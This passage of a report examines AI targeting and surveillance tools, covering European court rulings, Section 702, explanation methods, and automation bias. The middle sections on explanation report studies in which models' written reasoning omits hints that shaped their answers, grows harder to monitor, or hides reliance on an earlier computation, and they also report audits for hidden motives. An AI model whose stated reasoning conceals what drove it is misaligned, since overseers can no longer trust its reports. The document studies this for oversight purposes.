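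This works only if the check draws on records that the model has not already used. If each flag takes an hour to review, one analyst would need less than three years to work through the shorter list and about 55 years for the longer one. An agency with ten analysts and the longer list would have to raise the threshold, wait five years or shorten the review. If it shortens the review to a glance, its analysts will passively approve the flags. The ranking also determines who is missed, which in the Skynet test included half the known couriers.

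European courts have held that automated sorting intrudes on people even when no human opens their records, though they disagree about how much justification the sorting needs.

### Passenger data and the EU Court of Justice

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union send booking records, including itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage, to a police unit in the country concerned. The unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" designed to pick out passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) called this surveillance "continuous, untargeted and systematic" but upheld it under strict conditions.

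The Court cited a European Commission review of the system's performance. In 2018 and 2019, human checks found that at least five out of six people the software identified had been wrongly identified. This figure comes from real operations, so it does not depend on an assumption about how many terrorists there are. It covers matches against databases as well as against criteria, so it is not a measure of machine learning. It also shows that reviewers can reject most of the software's matches. It does not show how many of the remaining matches were correct, or how many dangerous passengers the system missed.

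Because of these errors, the Court required a person to review every match individually. The unit may pass a name to the police or another authority only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the unit must keep records of the automated processing and the review. An authority may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone, and if the reviewer and the software disagree, it must prefer the reviewer's result. Verfassungsblog (2023) highlights the Court's remark that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on this verification working properly.

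The CJEU had already applied the same principle in a case closer to national security, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It considered the automated analysis of phone traffic and location data, the kind Skynet used, in states facing a serious terrorist threat. The court held that because such analysis always has some margin of error, a person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against the individual.

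In the passenger case, the Court also excluded self-learning systems, for two reasons. First, the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them or their weights without human intervention or review. Second, such systems can be opaque. The Court reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, individual review may become redundant, and passengers may lose their right to an effective remedy because they cannot show that the result was discriminatory.

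It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so the argument from wording may not apply to it. The argument from opacity, however, applies equally to a frozen neural network. The Court's wording better supports a narrow reading that lets agencies use such models, but its reasons better support a broad reading that bars them.

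The Court's view of opacity is also a little too broad. A reviewer can compare dates of birth and discover that a match concerns a different person with the same name, without knowing how the software works. But when the only ground for a match is that someone's travel resembles a pattern, the reviewer can't check the match without knowing the pattern, and the passenger has nothing to rebut.

The Court held that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria to them at that stage. A judge who reviews the decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

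These rules bind the police units that handle passenger data. An intelligence service that collects data by its own means is largely outside EU law, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for national security.

### Danger in Germany, supervision in Strasbourg

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, focused on an earlier stage, before the software runs. Its *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) concerns two state laws that let police link separate databases and search across them. Police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year on hessenDATA, a platform that uses Palantir's software. Police in Hamburg had not yet used the power.

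The state governments argued that police faced growing amounts of data in many formats and would struggle to find signs of terrorism or organised crime in time using conventional searches. The Court agreed that automated analysis served a legitimate aim and could produce intelligence that less intrusive methods could not. But it ruled both provisions unconstitutional because they let police analyse almost unlimited data by almost any method without first having evidence of an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty.

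The Court tied the required justification to the design of the tool. An intrusion is more serious if the method can reveal more about a person, is more prone to error or discrimination, or makes links that are harder to retrace. A legislature that strictly limits the data and methods may let police act on a lower threshold, while an opaque tool with wide access to data needs a stronger reason before police use it. The Court was also concerned that the software could wrongly mark innocent people as suspects when their records happen to be in a police database.

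The Court judged the laws by what they permitted, regardless of whether the most intrusive methods, including self-learning systems, were available yet. It struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, on condition that police explained in writing, for each case, why the requirements were met.

The European Court of Human Rights deals more directly with intelligence agencies than any other court. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it considered Britain's bulk interception of communications, which Edward Snowden had exposed. It held that a state may intercept in bulk without reasonable suspicion of any particular person, because the purpose is often to discover unknown threats. It also held that the interference with privacy is slight when software intercepts communications and immediately discards them,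 and that it grows as the agency selects, examines and uses what remains. Agencies can fairly cite the ruling to support automated filtering.

The Court still found that the British system violated the right to privacy. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and officials needed no prior internal authorisation to use a term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address. The Court wanted agencies to justify each such term in advance as necessary and proportionate, and to record the justification. It did not consider machine-learned scores. But if a high score led an agency to search for the broker's phone number, the agency would have to record its reasons, and her score of 94 alone would be a weak justification.

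The three courts therefore require a reason at different stages. In Germany, police need one before they run a broad analysis. Under the EU's passenger rules, the software may check everyone on the covered flights, but a reviewer needs a reason before passing on a name. The Strasbourg court requires a reason when an agency starts searching for a particular person.

### Section 702 in late 2026

American law requires much less justification for surveillance of foreigners abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over their messages. The targets must be non-Americans "reasonably believed to be located outside the United States", and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The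 government does not have to suspect a target of any wrongdoing. Each year it submits its procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which, according to an article in Just Security, has no part in deciding whom the NSA targets.

The statute has no rule on targets that AI selects. It limits who may be a target and for what purpose, but not how the agency identifies targets, so an analyst may start from a model's score. The NSA's targeting procedures, which the court approves, do require the analyst to record why they believe the target is abroad and why they expect the surveillance to produce foreign intelligence. That is a checkable reason of a sort, though much weaker than suspicion. Overseas collection of the Skynet kind probably falls under a separate presidential order, and no court approves targets or procedures under that order.

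A 2026 report by PCLOB, the federal board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism, found that the agencies maintained a high rate of compliance in targeting, meaning that analysts followed the procedures. The compliance rate does not measure how many targets had any intelligence to offer, which one would need to know to judge a scoring model.

The surveillance court has ruled on software used to search messages that the agencies already hold. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer "filter tools", which analysts use to sift the data for people who have been in contact with foreign targets, so that the tools comply with the rules on searching for Americans. The opinion was still classified in May. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, maintains that the official counts of searches for Americans in 2025 are incomplete because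 of these tools and that abuses through them are probably going undetected. If so, the tools' design left reviewers without the records they needed.

Section 702 has lapsed. The U.S. Congress (2026) last extended its expiry from April 30 to June 12, and lawmakers failed to agree on another extension. Collection has continued because the law lets it run for as long as the court's annual authorisation lasts, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Existing orders allow it until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

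Supporters of Section 702 want it renewed before the new Congress meets in January. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Former officials writing in Just Security call it historically indispensable, but they worry about the rapid spread of AI in surveillance. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued for acting now because a renewal next year would be "very different". On December 9, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) reported that a renewal of at least 18 months was likely to go into one of several large spending and defence bills.

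Ball quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who fears that AI could "blow up" the already minimal limits on using Section 702 against Americans. According to the July article in Just Security, language models processing this data could also undermine the professional standards that are supposed to make intelligence reliable. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement above all. If it covered searches for Americans, officials would have to give a judge a reason before reading an American's messages. The NSA would still choose its foreign targets as it does now, and an analyst could still start with a score.

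## How explanations are produced and whether they are accurate

Suppose a judge asks why the freight broker scored 94, and the service answers that she changes SIM cards often. The score may have been based mainly on the district she lives in, in which case the explanation misdescribes the model. Or the score may have been based on the SIM changes, but the phone company had confused her records with a neighbour's. The explanation then describes the model accurately, but its claim about her is false. A better explanation method can correct the first error, but finding the second requires checking the phone records.

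### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest thing a tool can show is a confidence score, such as the 0.87 for the truck in the yard. The model computes both the label and the score from the image. The score looks like a probability, but the reviewer can treat it as one only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 87 per cent of outputs scored near 0.87 are correct.

Testers check calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores and counting how many were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 trucks that a tool labelled as launchers:

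| Average score in the group | Trucks | Actual launchers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 500 | 265 | 53% | 2 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.87 | 200 | 122 | 61% | 26 points |

Weighting each group's gap by the group's share of the trucks gives an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 26, or 9.2 points. Statisticians call this average the expected calibration error. A supplier who quotes only the average conceals that the tool is most overconfident in the group commanders are most likely to act on.

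Calibration also fails when the tool is used where launchers are rarer. Suppose it was perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the trucks were launchers. A score of 0.87 then means odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. In a district where only 1 truck in 100 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Even if the trucks look just like those in the test, the same image now gives odds of 6.7 to 99, a probability of about 6 per cent, but the screen still shows 0.87.

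A well-calibrated tool may still be unable to tell launchers from other trucks. A tool that gave every truck in that district a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding launchers.

Some tools give one confidence figure for several claims. The ICRC gives the example of a tool that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. Testers can count how often such vehicles turned out to be tanks, but they have no comparable way to count how often artillery was the best response, so the commander should not read the 85 per cent as support for the artillery recommendation.

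### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Even a well-calibrated score does not show the reasons behind it. Feature attribution divides the score among its inputs, so the reviewer sees a list such as "SIM changes +47, border visits +37". A widely used version relies on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing attribution methods share one form and proposed Shapley values as the standard for all of them.

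The Shapley value of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights each change so that the sum is the average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

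Take an invented threat score with two inputs. For the broker, the model gives:

- 10 if neither input is known, which is the average score in the population
- 30 if only her SIM changes are known
- 20 if only her border visits are known
- 94 if both are known

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

- SIM changes: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (94 − 20) = 10 + 37 = 47
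- Border visits: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (94 − 30) = 5 + 32 = 37

The starting value and the two contributions add up to 94 (10 + 47 + 37). Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and contributions must sum to the score, an absent input must receive no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when the model changes to depend on that input more.

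These figures are correct but easy to misread. A reviewer might conclude that border visits are worth 37 points. On their own they add only 10, but withholding them from the model would cut the broker's score by 64, from 94 to 30. The list doesn't show that 54 of the 84 points above the average arise only because the two habits occur together, or that the formula splits those 54 equally between them. The +47 for SIM changes describes how the model scored her, not whether the model was right, so it doesn't show that SIM changes are suspicious.

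Real tools have many more inputs. Skynet's 80 features form 2⁸⁰ possible groups, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, too many to try one by one. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model. Faster methods exist for some types of model, including decision trees, but general-purpose software approximates the result, often by assuming that the inputs are independent.

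Phone records violate the assumption that habits are independent, because people who cross borders often change SIM cards to avoid roaming charges. To estimate the effect of one habit without the other, the explanation software gives the model combinations of behaviour that few real people show, and the model's scores for those combinations may mean very little.

### Heat maps

For an image, attribution software calculates how strongly each pixel or region affected the output and shows the results as colours over the picture. On the image of the yard, the long tube on the truck might be shaded red.

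A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. The tube could be highlighted whether the output was "launcher" or "drilling rig". In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave an example in which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on one photograph of a dog. Highlighting the tube adds little, because an analyst would have looked there anyway. The map is more informative when it highlights something unexpected, such as a shadow or a caption in the corner of the frame.

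A worse problem with some early heat maps was that they barely depended on what the model had learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran "sanity checks" in which they replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers. This erases everything the model has learned, so a map that depends on the model should change completely. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods passed, which is a minimum requirement because it shows that they depend on the model in some way, but it doesn't prove that their maps are accurate.

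### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. The explanation in the broker's file might be that she would not have been flagged if she had changed SIM cards three times instead of seven. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the altered record, so it's easier to verify than a heat map or a list of contributions.

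A counterfactual explanation can mislead by omission. Dozens of small changes might bring the broker's score below the threshold of 90, but the software displays only one or two. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the developer weighed a SIM card against a trip to the border. If the developer set the software never to vary a person's home district, the explanation cannot show that the broker would not have been flagged if she lived in another part of the country.

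Language models can also write counterfactuals about their own outputs, but these are less dependable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then tried to edit the text just enough to change its own answer, and the researchers fed the edited text back to see whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

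The researchers also tried asking the models to identify their key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often. The prompt therefore made the explanations look more sensible but less accurate. The models came from older families, and current ones would probably do better on tasks this simple, but a reviewer still cannot judge a counterfactual's accuracy by how reasonable it looks.

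### How researchers test faithfulness

The flip test is an example of a general method. Researchers usually cannot directly observe what drove a large model's output, so they change something and check whether the output changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a version that alters one factor in the input and runs the model again. An explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the factor when the factor changed the decision and omits it when it didn't.

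Testers could delete the database entry that lists the yard as an army store and run the tool again. If the recommendation disappears, the original explanation should have mentioned the entry. If the recommendation stays the same, an explanation that gave the entry as the main reason was wrong.

Language models complicate such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) states that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change the output. If a tester deletes the entry once, any change in the output may therefore be random, so the tester needs to run the model many times with and without the entry.

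*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) raises a deeper objection. A model that explains an answer after giving it performs a new computation, which may not draw on whatever produced the answer. If the explanation omits a factor that affected the answer, the new computation may have ignored that factor or used it without mentioning it. The text is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

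Different tests of faithfulness give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason. If a supplier advertises explanations that are "92 per cent faithful", a buyer should ask which test produced the figure and what kind of task it used.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn a folder of intelligence reports into a paragraph that reads like a good analyst's memo. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reviewer may see all of this reasoning, a summary of it, or only the final answer.

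In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an answer that someone had suggested and an answer contained in metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length and apparent care are poor signs of accuracy. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

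Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7 per cent of cases, and the best did so in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted its result better than its size did. This variation is fairly encouraging for buyers, who can measure it and choose a model accordingly.

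When the hint was a suggested answer, the average was 53.9 per cent. A commander who types "this looks like a launcher to me" has given the tool such a hint. The remark may lead the tool to agree, even though its explanation covers only the shape of the tube.

A reviewer who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than one who also sees the reasoning text. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could partly reflect the brevity of final answers. Keyword searches are also crude, and Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

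*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints, which are artificial. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically opposed questions, with a different argument for each. Testers could try this on the yard example by asking whether the truck is more likely a launcher than a drilling rig, and then the reverse. If the model confidently answers "yes" to both, at least one of its arguments is unsound.

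Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's stated reasoning can reveal harmful behaviour even when it does not fully match the computation behind it. A memo that mentions a phone near the yard at least gives the analyst a claim to check.

A model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they grow more capable. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

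### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasoning omits too much, researchers can try to read its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a short text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

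In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. In a targeting tool, the same behaviour would produce a summary that appears to rest on a database query but reports what the model had inferred before running the query.

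The translations also contain many invented claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for claims about the text the model was reading. Evaluators judged 64 per cent of claims about the text's general theme plausible, but only 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Readers can check these claims against the text, but a reviewer would want claims about the model's reasoning, which they cannot check that way.

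The same article reports an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters started the training with deliberately false descriptions. The resulting system reconstructed 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. This shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The model is dated and the training set was small, so larger systems may behave differently.

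Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the translations for themes and confirming findings by other methods. It also reports that automated auditors found the hidden motive of a model trained to have one 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translations, and less than 3 per cent without them. Auditors who examine a tool before an army fields it have time to confirm such findings, but a reviewer with 72 seconds does not. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less as models grow more capable.

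### Source trails and wrong data

A faithful explanation of the tool's recommendation about the yard might be that the military database lists it as an army store. If the army sold the yard four years ago, the explanation still accurately describes why the tool made the recommendation, but the recommendation is wrong.

A source trail addresses this problem directly by letting the reviewer open the original image, intercept or database entry and see how old it is. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, make such a trail a design requirement for a tool to support Brazil's armed forces. They suggest measuring the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence. Their design is conceptual, with no prototype.

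A complete chain of sources can still mislead. The tool may attach documents that it retrieved but that had no effect on its recommendation. Testers can check for this by removing a document and running the tool again. Three reports that seem to confirm one another independently may all come from one informant. A six-year-old entry may also carry today's date because a clerk corrected its spelling, so the reviewer needs to know when someone last observed the site.

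The other kinds of explanation differ in how much they help a reviewer discover bad data:

| What the reviewer sees | Can it expose false or stale data? |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | No. The score can be high because the stale entry agrees with everything else. |
| Feature attribution | Indirectly. It identifies the inputs with the most influence, but not their age or origin. |
| Heat map | Rarely. It may reveal a response to a smudge or caption, but not the date of the image. |
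| Counterfactual | Indirectly. It identifies a fact on which the result depends, so the reviewer knows what to check. |
| Source trail | Yes for stale data, if it gives the date of observation. Detecting a recent falsehood requires another source. |
| Language model's reasons | Only if they cite a dated source that the reviewer opens. Otherwise they may present an old entry as a current fact. |

A counterfactual and a source trail work well together. The counterfactual could show that the tool would not have proposed the yard without the database entry, and the trail could show that the entry is six years old. A reviewer with little time would then know which of the three signals to examine.

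### Models simple enough to read

In a 2019 article, Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop adding explanations to opaque models and instead build models that people can read. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reviewer doesn't know which ones. Lundberg and Lee also hold that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, though they accept complex models for the sake of accuracy.

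Rudin disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, three short rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. A defendant can check every input to the three rules, but COMPAS uses so many survey answers that, Rudin observes, typing errors can go unnoticed and affect whether someone goes free.

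Her argument applies well to phone records. Suppose the broker's score came from a table that assigned eight points to each SIM change. An analyst would see seven changes and 56 points, and could check the count with the phone company. Skynet's 80 features were also structured data with meanings people could understand. An agency that wants to use an opaque model on such data should first have to show that the model finds clearly more couriers than a readable one at the same false positive rate.

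A courier who learned the table would keep the same SIM card to avoid being flagged, though the agency could withhold the table from the public and still show it to a judge. Even with a simple, readable formula, most of the people flagged may be innocent because couriers are rare.

Images and language are harder to analyze with fixed rules. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and a launcher's tube can appear at any size and angle, in sunlight or under a net, so nobody has a short list of rules about pixel brightness that would find it. In an intercepted call, "the package" may be a bomb or a gift, depending on the rest of the conversation. The ICRC acknowledges that tools with fixed rules are more predictable and easier to explain, but notes that they are less useful for complex assessments involving variables that nobody can encode.

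Rudin and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a model could show an analyst that a tube in an image resembled one on a known launcher. The analyst could compare the two photographs but couldn't see how the model's neural network calculated the resemblance.

Neural networks may also be easier to interpret than Rudin's critics and supporters assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that after ordinary improvements in design, researchers can easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an image model. He presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general. Even if it holds, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself give commanders a reason they could assess.

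Developers can use an opaque model only for the task that needs one. A neural network could find the truck, and a short written rule could determine whether the label, the phone data and the database entry together justify a nomination. If the rule had required an ownership record less than three years old, the tool would not have nominated the yard and would have shown the analyst why.

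## How people review a machine's recommendation

A source trail or a written rule keeps some bad recommendations from reaching a reviewer, but others will still arrive. The number of errors that get past the reviewer depends on how many the tool makes and what share of them the reviewer catches.

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. On average, this gives:

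| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right recommendations | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Total | 932.5 | 67.5 | 1,000 |

Review cuts the share of wrong recommendations among those that go ahead from 5 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. It also produces 67.5 rejections, 70 per cent of them mistaken. A commander who looks only at the rejections might decide that the reviewers are a nuisance, although they have stopped 20 wrongful strikes. Stopping those strikes is well worth 47.5 delays if staff can reconsider the wrongly rejected targets the next day. A mistaken rejection does more harm when the target is a launcher about to fire at a town.

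The number of wrong recommendations approved equals the total number of recommendations, times the tool's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses. If an army approves 30 wrong recommendations when its tool produces 1,000, it will approve 150 when faster software produces 5,000 at the same rates.

A more accurate tool helps less than one might expect, because people check reliable advice less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of them, so 30 get through. If developers halve the errors to 25, but the reviewer, now used to good advice, catches only 10 per cent, 22.5 get through. An army that assumed an unchanged catch rate would have expected 15.

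Careful review also takes time. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 recommendations take about 333 hours to review. To finish in a day, an army would need 42 people, each reviewing for eight hours without a break. Ten people working the same hours would have 4.8 minutes per recommendation. At 72 seconds each, three people could review all 1,000 in a day.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what the tool missed

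*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the yard because the tool labelled a drilling rig a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool gave no alert. An analyst might overlook a clinic beside the yard because no blue box marks it, or never open a courier's file because the model scored him 60.

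The 1,000 recommendations above don't show what the tool left out, so a reviewer could catch every wrong one and still miss the clinic. Commanders who choose among a tool's options face the same problem, which War on the Rocks (2026) attributes to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation.

A recent near miss shows how hard it is for outsiders to diagnose automation bias. According to CNN, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. Keating (2026) discusses the incident in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* and thinks it looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but acknowledges that the CNN report does not explain how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn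 Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI, though AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

Reviewers can also trust a tool too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues interpret the USS Vincennes's shooting down of the Iranian airliner this way. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. Wood instead blames overconfidence in the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

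### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The standard military example of automation bias comes from the invasion of Iraq. On March 22, 2003, an American crew fired a Patriot interceptor at what they took for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. It was a returning British Tornado, and both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the Patriot systems misidentified both aircraft as enemy missiles. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

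A crew that believed the system's label of an anti-radiation missile had a strong reason to fire quickly, since such a missile would have been heading for their own radar. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for telling friend from foe both failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. Someone who doubted the label therefore had to go against both the machine's output and the unit's usual practice.

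The following year, the general in charge of air defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes his concern about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation". These phrases describe his worries when he commissioned the work, though writers often cite them as a diagnosis.

Other explanations put less weight on the crews. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that earlier software decisions by procurement officials and contractors were central, though human error also played a part. These accounts are compatible, since the tool supplied a false positive and the people who could have intervened had little time and had learned to rely on the machine.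 Either more vigilant crews or software that did not mistake a jet for a missile might have saved the aircraft.

### Two experiments with the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples were representative of adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and of urban adults in Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

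In most test rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

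This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these rates combine cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The low rate at the expert end is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

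In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was deliberately worthless. Participants could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

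| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted ended up doing worse than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Making the robot less humanlike had little effect. Even a machine that showed its verdict in a text box led people to reverse 65.1 per cent of their answers.

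Participants had only a fading memory to set against the robot's answer, because the reappearing image contained nothing that could settle the question. These figures therefore do not mean that an analyst would abandon a correct judgement six times in ten. Participants rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets, but it does resemble the position of an official who must decide whether to disagree with a label without seeing the image or intercept behind it.

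### Studies with cadets and soldiers

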